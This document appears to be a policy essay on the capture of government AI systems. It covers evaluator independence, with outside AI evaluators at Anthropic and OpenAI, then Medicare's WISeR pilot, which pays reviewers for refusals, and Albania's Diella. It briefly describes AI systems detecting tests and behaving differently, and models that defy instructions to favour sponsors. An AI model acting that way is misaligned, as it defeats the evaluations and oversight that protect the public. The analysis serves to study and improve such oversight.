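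A special interest could exploit an AI system's ability to recognize when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers caught the company by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An agency can use a similar method by adding invented claims to the daily queue, formatted like all the others, and comparing those decisions with the ones in the official test. Old files with stale dates and placeholder names would reveal the test.

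### Who pays the examiner

Human regulators have long relied on tests that others run, and the results can depend on who pays. Companies that issue bonds pay credit-rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), to judge how likely the companies are to repay. Until the early 1970s, investors paid instead. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave bonds higher ratings than S&P did on average. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

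The consequences were worst with mortgage securities. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Fees were only part of the cause, because the agencies' statistical models also underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. But an issuer could ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the most generous, much as a company on Chatbot Arena could test 27 versions of a model and publish one.

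At Boeing, the pressure on evaluators came from their employer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check the company's designs on its behalf. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

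The Boeing case is weaker evidence than the ratings study because it is one programme with no comparison group, and because the FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer. It does show why agencies delegate, since the FAA lacked the staff and specialist knowledge to check everything itself. An agency that has just lost its engineers will be in the same position with an AI system, and the vendor will often be the only party that knows how to test it.

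The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factory inspections in India. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to have an annual audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 of the plants at random for a new system, under which

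- the experimenters assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- technicians revisited some of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. False readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the arrangements probably mattered more than the auditors' characters. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction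 at the dirtiest plants.

In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the experiment raised an auditor's income from an honest report relative to a false one. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so it's hard to know how much each contributed. The repeat measurements were also unusually easy to interpret, because a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney. Repeating an evaluation of a benefits system requires a second group of experts to decide the same claims, and the two groups will disagree about some of them. An agency could still copy most of the design by charging every vendor a fee, paying evaluators from the common fund, assigning them by lot and having a second team retest a sample. I expect vendors would object most to the random assignment, because they could no longer choose their evaluator.

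### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to this in AI is a set of voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in late 2026. They cover safety risks, such as models escaping human control, not decisions about permits or benefits. But agencies buy models from these companies, and the terms show what a developer will accept when no law requires it.

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*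 (2026). METR can afford to refuse such money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its payment arrangement is better than that of Moody's, which is paid by the customers it rates.

Publication is a harder problem. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic said it could not veto METR's reports but could require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

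The first large test of the new access came on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The work began in August, so older terms may have applied.

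In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator who feared losing a customer might have left out that second, unwelcome finding. But neither readers nor Parliament can check the reasoning behind the larger assessment. When a committee of British MPs asked for the unredacted text, White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

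Anthropic also still chooses its examiners, whereas a factory in Gujarat under the new system couldn't refuse an auditor. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give OpenAI more control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. It may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about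 models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay may be reasonable when a report describes a security flaw, but it would do real damage if an agency had to renew a contract before the report came out.

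Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines faces the same temptation as a regulator who hopes for a job in the industry. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are the usual remedies for human officials.

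Critics complain most about access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not reach a firm conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo could say so because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits of its own work, whereas rating agencies' customers had no comparable warning in 2006.

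AI companies have largely stopped paying evaluators directly, but they still choose the evaluators, decide what the evaluators see and edit what they publish. A government agency has more bargaining power than a nonprofit because it can refuse to buy. It also has less reason to accept redactions. A company's training methods may be a trade secret, but knowing what share of eligible claimants its system turns away would not help a competitor build a better system.

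## Procurement: Medicare's AI reviewers and how their vendors are paid

An agency has the most power over a vendor before it signs the contract. The contract then settles much of the policy, because it defines the system's purpose and which results earn the vendor money. It can also keep the system's workings secret and make the vendor expensive to replace.

A vendor's payment terms can change decisions while the law stays the same. Suppose a statute entitles patients to an operation when it is medically necessary, and the contract pays the vendor for each operation its system denies. The vendor then has a financial reason to build a system that applies a narrow definition of "necessary", and it can do so without bribing anyone or hiding a loyalty in the model.

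Secrecy makes such a slant hard to find. Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers partly on those scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their own scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their due-process claim go forward, and the district settled. Nobody showed that SAS had slanted the scores, but the secrecy would have hidden a slant if there had been one.

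The cost of changing vendors, often called lock-in, weakens the agency's response even when it finds a problem. Suppose the agency would have to spend $4 million to convert records, retrain staff and run new tests, and three years remain on the contract. The agency would gain by switching only if a competitor were worth over $1.3 million more a year. Within that margin, the current vendor can raise its price or ignore complaints. Switching costs even more if the vendor owns the fine-tuned model and the log of past decisions, because the agency would have to start again without either.

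### How WISeR works

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is the best-documented example of a contract that could shape AI decisions in this way. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient, a requirement known as prior authorisation. WISeR is among the largest expansions of prior authorisation in the programme's history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025).

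The pilot began on 1 January 2026 and is expected to run until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Six companies handle one state each. Genzeon has New Jersey, Zyter has Arizona, Virtix Health has Washington and Innovaccer has Ohio. The other two companies listed in EFF's *FOIA Request* (2026), Humata Health and Cohere Health (a different company from the AI developer Cohere), cover Oklahoma and Texas.

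A doctor can ask the company for approval in advance, and the company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A doctor who doesn't ask can go ahead with the treatment, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lets software approve a request without human help but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal (*Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)*, 2025).

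The regional contractors that process Medicare's bills must follow the companies' decisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, therefore concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims to the companies.

The AI may influence refusals even though a clinician has to review them. Suppose a company's software approves any request it rates at least 90% likely to meet the coverage rules and sends the rest to a clinician. If the company raises that threshold to 99%, more requests go to a clinician, who may refuse them, although the coverage rules haven't changed. Clinicians may also defer to the software's recommendations. The public doesn't know how the companies set such thresholds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation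 (EFF), a digital-rights group that has sued for the pilot's records, notes that little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on.

### A quarter of the spending averted

CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend because of their refusals. The exact method appears in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), and for a refused request it amounts to

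payment = B × (1 − D) × 0.25 × Q

*B* is the regional benchmark. CMS averages what Medicare spent per visit, excluding the patient's share, across the past year's paid claims for the treatment in that state. The average includes most other services billed for the same day, so it can exceed the price of the treatment itself.

*D* is a discount for savings Medicare would have made anyway. It equals the share of claims for the treatment that the regional contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025.

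The 0.25 is the payment rate, which is 25% for every treatment and place. The guide states this rate, while GAO describes the arrangement without giving one.

*Q* is a quality multiplier based on a score out of 100. A company that scores at least 85 receives its full payment. A score from 60 to 84 reduces the payment to 95%, and anything lower reduces it to 90%.

Suppose Medicare spends $2,500 on an average visit for some treatment and contractors used to refuse 4% of claims for it. A company with a good quality score then earns $600 for each refusal ($2,500 × 0.96 × 0.25 × 1) and nothing for an approval. When the company reviews a claim after treatment, CMS applies the same percentages to the actual claim amount.

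The company keeps the $600 only if the refusal stands. CMS doesn't pay if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, and it takes the money back if someone later wins an appeal. But some doctors and patients give up. If 20% of wrongful refusals are overturned, the company still earns an average of $480 from each one. CMS pays the same amount for a correct refusal as for a wrongful one that nobody challenges.

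To remove the incentive, quality penalties would therefore have to take back at least $480 for each wrongful refusal. The multiplier reduces payment by at most 10%, or $60 per paid refusal. It also applies to correct refusals, so a company with many of them has more to lose, and the comparison has to cover its whole caseload. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests and should refuse 2,000 of them.

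| | Refuses only those 2,000 | Also wrongly refuses 800 others |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that stand | 2,000 | 2,640 |
| Pay with full quality multiplier | $1,200,000 | $1,584,000 |
| Pay with lowest quality multiplier | $1,080,000 | $1,425,600 |

The company that wrongly refuses 800 patients and receives the lowest multiplier still earns about $226,000 more than the careful company with a perfect score. Wrongful refusals become profitable at about 278, or 3.5% of the requests the company ought to approve. Below that number, the multiplier would make them unprofitable, provided that they pushed the company's score below 60.

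Refusals also cost the company money, because it has to pay a clinician to review each one and receives a single payment however often the doctor resubmits. If those costs averaged $150, a wrongful refusal would still net the company $330. CMS's power to withhold payments altogether or end a company's participation is probably the stronger deterrent, but it works only if CMS finds the wrongful refusals and is willing to act.

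Two smaller rules add to the problem. Since July 2026, doctors who have made at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved can skip the reviews. The company earns nothing from an exempt doctor's requests, so it has a reason, though probably a weak one, to keep doctors below the threshold. Two refusals are enough to keep a doctor with ten requests below it. Under the second rule, if a doctor resubmits after 120 days and the company then approves the treatment, CMS counts this as a new request, and the company appears to keep its payment for the original refusal.

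### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 and published about the first 1,000 pages of records in September. According to EFF (2026), two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. A planning document from June 2025 included the option of extending prior authorisation to more urgent care, such as air ambulances and cancer treatment.

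About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS didn't postpone the start, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A vendor earns nothing if it approves every request, so at least one vendor accepted lost income rather than use a system it didn't trust to refuse patients.

EFF published more than 800 further pages on 27 October, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced. They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the main complaints:

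- On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
- On 20 February, it told Innovaccer that its online portal had missed even an extended deadline, and threatened to withhold payments.
- On 27 February, it wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent no decision letters at all.
- On 17 March, it questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

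Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said had not affected clinical reviews. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines, according to healthcareuncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

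The University of Washington's medical system told Senator Cantwell's office in April that approvals were taking an average of 15 to 20 days, up from three days for standard requests and one for urgent ones before the pilot. Almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal steroid injections. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, who has had such injections every quarter for years, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one.

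Most of this evidence suggests a rushed launch rather than greed, since the companies earn nothing from a late letter or a broken portal. The payment incentive is a more plausible explanation for the refusals at Virtix, but there are others. Doctors new to the process may have sent incomplete paperwork, which is a permitted reason for refusal, and CMS chose these treatments because it suspected that many were unnecessary. There seems to be no public figure for how many of the refusals were wrong, and without one, a high refusal rate can't show whether the incentive caused them. As Hanson notes, the letters also don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

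### CMS's defence

To make the case for AI review, CMS's request for applications cites estimates that about a quarter of American health spending is wasteful and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary surgery can also injure patients. Doctors have their own financial incentive to provide more services, because traditional Medicare pays them for each one. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, an otherwise critical article. A reviewer with no reason to refuse anything would do nothing to counter that incentive.

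CMS also has evidence that prior authorisation can work. After Medicare introduced it for certain outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of prior authorisation for regular, non-emergency ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

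That evidence supports prior authorisation more than it supports WISeR's way of paying reviewers. In traditional Medicare, regional contractors decide prior-authorisation requests, and GAO reports that CMS pays them according to what their reviews cost, not how much they refuse. The earlier results therefore suggest that Medicare can reduce spending without giving reviewers a share of the savings.

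Medicare already pays its Recovery Auditors a percentage of the overpayments they find. But as GAO points out, they review claims only after Medicare has paid. The patient has had the treatment by then, so a mistake costs the hospital money and creates paperwork, whereas a mistaken refusal under WISeR can stop or delay the treatment itself.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards meant to discourage wrongful refusals. Besides the clinician's review and the recovery of payments after an appeal, there are two options for doctors, who can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with another clinician. CMS also audits the companies' decisions. It stresses that the coverage rules have not changed, so the companies may refuse only what Medicare already declined to cover.

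The last safeguard is the most important for judging capture, because auditors can check decisions against written coverage rules. Appeals and resubmissions catch only the refusals that someone contests. A clinician can stop a bad refusal, but the clinician works for the company, which earns money when the refusal stands. CMS's audits avoid both weaknesses if they sample refusals at random, including uncontested ones. If auditors find many errors, CMS can end a company's participation, which would cost the company far more than the multiplier does.

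### GAO and the votes in Congress

Four Democratic senators asked GAO in December 2025 whether CMS should have sent the pilot to Congress before starting it. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to both chambers, which can then vote to cancel them. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees CMS, replied that the notice announcing WISeR was only guidance and that the Act didn't apply.

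GAO disagreed on 12 May 2026, finding that the notice was a rule, partly because new decision-makers, using new technology and paid in a new way, could change which claims Medicare approves. It did not find that the companies were deciding badly, and said the eventual effects were unclear.

The finding allowed opponents to seek a vote that a Senate filibuster couldn't block, as the Medicare Policy Initiative explains in *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). On 20 May, they introduced a resolution to repeal the pilot. Olsen reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026) that the Senate defeated the attempt on 16 July in a party-line vote. Hanson gives the count as 46 to 50.

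Some Republicans also opposed the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that did not block the pilot. As of early December 2026, the pilot is still running. But the temporary law expires on 11 December and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, so Congress could soon cut off the pilot's funding.

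### Capture, bad incentive or chosen policy

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture requires a benchmark, a shift away from it, and evidence that a special interest intended the shift and worked to cause it. For WISeR, Medicare's coverage rules are an unusually good benchmark. A shift away from them remains unproven, because the public has refusal counts and complaints but doesn't know what share of refusals broke the rules.

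The evidence of intent is weaker still. CMS announced the pilot, published the payment formula and defended both before Congress. The companies applied for work on terms the government had offered, as did dozens of others, and EFF's records include 66 applications. No public evidence shows that any of the companies wrote the formula or bought influence over it.

On the present evidence, WISeR is a policy that the government chose, with a badly designed incentive. The government may lawfully scrutinise these treatments more closely, although in GAO's view CMS skipped a legally required step. Paying reviewers for refusals is harder to defend, partly because lawmakers had already recognised the danger elsewhere. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a guide to Medicare's payment schemes, describes the arrangement as a departure from prior authorisation laws, which generally restrict paying reviewers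 based on their coverage decisions.

The pilot could still become a case of capture. If a company learned that its software was denying care to patients who met the rules, and left it unchanged because the denials were profitable, it would be deliberately directing public decisions towards its own interest. The same would be true if companies hid error rates from CMS while lobbying to extend the pilot. The most useful evidence would be internal records showing how a company chose its approval threshold and whether anyone compared the options by revenue.

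When selecting the companies, CMS asked each one on the application form to estimate the savings it expected to achieve. If CMS gave much weight to these estimates, it would have favoured the companies that expected to refuse the most care. CMS also wanted companies with experience of prior authorisation for other insurers, including those that sell Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Medicare Advantage insurers might gain if traditional Medicare became as restrictive as their own plans, which is a reason to examine the companies' other customers. However, no evidence has emerged that any insurer used WISeR to make traditional Medicare more restrictive.

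### Paying for accuracy instead

The simplest remedy is to pay vendors the same fee whatever they decide. In the invented case, this removes the $480 reward for a wrongful refusal.

A flat fee, however, biases the vendor toward approval. Suppose the vendor receives $60 per request, an automatic approval costs it $5, and a refusal costs it $100 because a clinician has to read the file. It makes $55 on every approval and loses $40 on every refusal, so it would earn the most by approving everything. Makers of unnecessary treatments would benefit. CMS could avoid the problem by paying for clinicians' time separately. A flat fee also lacks the main advantage of paying vendors from savings, which is that the government owes little if the vendor saves nothing.

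If an agency insists on paying from savings, it needs penalties tied to individual errors rather than a 10% cut. Suppose auditors recheck a random 2% of refusals and always recognise a wrongful one. If the vendor expects to earn $480 from each wrongful refusal, the fine for each one they find would have to be about $24,000 to cancel the gain. If they rechecked 20%, a fine of about $2,400 would be enough. Auditors should also recheck approvals, so that the vendor doesn't avoid fines by approving requests it should refuse.

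For those audits, auditors need a contractual right to see more than the results. The experiments on hidden loyalties suggest that they should see the training data and an earlier copy of the model, as well as the decisions. For a system like WISeR, they also need the approval threshold, every change to it, and a record of what the software recommended before the clinician decided. CMS reserved the right to audit the companies every year and to make extra checks when necessary, which is a good start. The public has less access, since EFF had to sue to obtain contracts and status reports.

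Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold most of this. A vendor can show its code to an auditor who promises confidentiality. An agency can also require the vendor to agree, before the contract is signed, that its payment terms, refusal rates and error rates will be published. At that stage, a vendor that objects can still decline the contract, and the agency can choose another vendor.

Portability means that the agency can take its data, test cases and, ideally, the adapted model to another supplier. WISeR's vendors are easier to replace than those of many government systems, because CMS can end a company's participation for poor performance and the regional contractors still know how to review claims. Having six vendors also lets CMS compare them. If one company refuses similar requests twice as often as the other five do, CMS has a reason to investigate, though differences in patients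 and doctors between states might explain the gap. Competition helps only if the agency is willing to replace a vendor, and Innovaccer was still the contractor for Ohio months after the February warnings.

CMS's conflict-of-interest rules require the companies to disclose their owners and financial interests and to adopt a policy on their directors' conflicts, and forbid them to sell anything to doctors in connection with approvals. These rules could expose a reviewer secretly owned by a maker of nerve stimulators, but they don't address the conflict CMS created by paying for refusals. For other agencies, the most useful addition would be a list of the vendor's customers. A permit office should know if the company that adapts its model earns ten times as much from cement manufacturers as from the office.

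Federal purchasing rules cover some of these points. The main rules for buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to guard against vendor lock-in through terms on portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. It also bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. A second memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, directs agencies to require that large language models meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to obtain basic documents from vendors about each model and its acceptable uses.

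Neither memorandum forbids an agency to pay a vendor for each refusal. M-25-22 encourages contracts that reward performance, which makes sense only if the agency counts wrongful refusals as bad performance. M-25-22 probably doesn't govern WISeR, because it applies to purchases that agencies opened for bids from about October 2025, and CMS had invited applications that June. CMS also described its payment method as a replacement for "the traditional acquisition-based approach". An agency may therefore avoid rules written for purchases by calling its purchase a payment experiment.

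### Building the system in public hands

A government could avoid most of these contract problems by building the system itself. Its engineers would have no share in the savings and no trade secret to protect from the agency. They could keep every version of the model, and no vendor could charge the agency for leaving.

Few agencies could train a large language model from scratch, but their staff could adapt an open-weight one. They could also use Apertus, a model that two Swiss public universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released in 2025 along with documentation of its training data. An auditor could search that data for planted text about kiln dust, whereas most makers of commercial models don't allow such a search. But a publicly built model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, and a less capable reviewer also harms patients.

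Staffing is the harder obstacle. Engineers who can fine-tune and test such systems earn far more in industry, and an agency that loses them may end up with a system that nobody understands. Many agencies would then hire contractors to maintain their systems, which would bring back much of the dependence they meant to escape.

Public ownership doesn't end lobbying either. The Internal Revenue Service built Direct File, a free website for filing simple tax returns, and opened it to taxpayers in 2024. Companies that sell tax software had long opposed a government alternative, and the Trump administration withdrew the site before the 2026 filing season. The administration cited cost and low use, among other reasons, so the case doesn't prove that the companies caused the decision. But a special interest that can't win a contract can still lobby to close the public system or change who directs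 it. When an agency builds its own system, its leaders also have sole control of the standing instructions and can rewrite them without a vendor's cooperation.

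## Operator control: Albania's Diella, Grok and instructions from above

Whoever runs an AI system can keep changing it long after it has passed its tests. Most of these changes need no engineering skill, and some take less than a minute.

### What an operator can change after the tests

Suppose the permit office in the cement example finishes its evaluation in March and approves the system. In April, an official adds the line to the system prompt that lets applicants supply missing dust measurements later. The model is still the one the evaluators tested, but applications that would have failed in March now pass.

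The operator can also change the information and tools available to the model. The model consults a library of guidance, past decisions and health studies, and whoever manages the library can remove the study that links kiln dust to asthma. The model may also have a connection to the state's air-quality sensors, and if the operator disconnects them, it has to rely on the applicant's own figures. The operator may also switch to another version of the model, perhaps for a legitimate reason such as a lower price, and the March results then apply to a system the office no longer uses.

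The operator also decides which cases reach the model. Suppose the office treats any kiln enlargement of less than 25% as a minor change, which needs no dust study and does not go to the AI system. A company that enlarges its kiln by 24% three times ends up with 1.24 × 1.24 × 1.24 ≈ 1.91 times the original capacity, and the system that the evaluators tested never receives an application.

A minister can also change what human staff do, but has to go through them. To have missing measurements overlooked everywhere, the minister would tell a division head, who would tell forty engineers. Some would want the order in writing, and one might call a journalist. Even if the minister withdrew the order a week later, the engineers would remember it. With an AI system, an operator could insert the same instruction on Monday and delete it on Friday, after it had affected 300 decisions. Unless the system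 logged the change, only the person who typed it would know.

This resistance from staff isn't always good for the public, since officials can also obstruct an elected government's policy because they dislike it. Operators also don't fully control their models. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, some models kept recommending sponsored flights against instructions. Instructions to a model are text, so an agency that saves every version has a better record of its orders than it would of a minister's phone calls.

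### Diella, from chatbot to minister

Albania's Diella is the best-known attempt to give an AI system authority over public contracts. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the portal, built it on OpenAI and Microsoft models, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. Diella helps people apply for public services online. Jakes reports in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* that this removes the bribes they used to pay for documents and appointments.

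On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. It would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" and described Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

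Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, so observers regarded Diella's appointment as symbolic, according to the law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). The president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for establishing and running the virtual minister, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains. He therefore has formal authority over a system meant to prevent corruption in his own government's contracts.

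Diella has done much less than its title of minister suggests. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot", and the government had released no details of its training data, code or human supervision. In January 2026, Jakes reported that it would soon summarise bids and help to assess which bidder was best qualified. It was still technically a chatbot in February, according to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. In August, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

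Diella has no publicly documented role in judging bids, so it seems premature to say, as analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations did in December 2025, that it has made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Jakes also reports that nobody can measure how much corruption Diella has prevented.

Rama described the plan in a speech on the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, published by the Council of Ministers. Much of the procurement process would run without human involvement, every step would be auditable, and a commission would make the final decision "based on all the information provided by Diella". If the commission read only Diella's summaries of the bids, Diella could largely determine who won the contract without formally awarding it. Rama also said that the government had moved purchasing from the ministries to one central body. This may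 improve expertise, but it also leaves special interests with fewer offices to influence.

A year after the appointment, Rama made a more limited claim. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account.

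### The case against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and deputy director, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that SPAK, the special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. Prosecutors named two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, as the group's leaders.

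SPAK has investigated 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated contract values and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen tenders, IntelliNews reports, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

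These remain accusations. By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but indicted none of them. French police arrested Beqiraj in July, and Albanian police arrested Agasi on 26 August. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. On 12 October, Karçanaj, by then AKSHI's former director, spent more than three hours at the prosecutors' office, where she must report twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*. The investigation was continuing.

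There is no public evidence that anyone altered Diella's outputs. IntelliNews reported that the tenders allegedly affected did not include Diella's development. The system also isn't known to have judged a bid that someone could have wanted to influence.

The case is still relevant because AKSHI controls Diella. If the charges are true, people in a position to change Diella's instructions were already rigging tenders by other means. Soon after Diella's appointment, Kayser-Bril argued in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that software could make collusion easier. He wrote that officials and bidders who collude risk discovery, whereas a change to the code or the training data could favour chosen bidders without leaving a trace.

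Rama answered that anyone who wants to review Diella's work manually will be able to. That would be a strong safeguard if reviewers could see every version of the instructions as well as the bids and scores. But AKSHI handled several of the contracts under investigation through procedures classified as state secrets. If the same secrecy covered Diella's records, outsiders could not check them.

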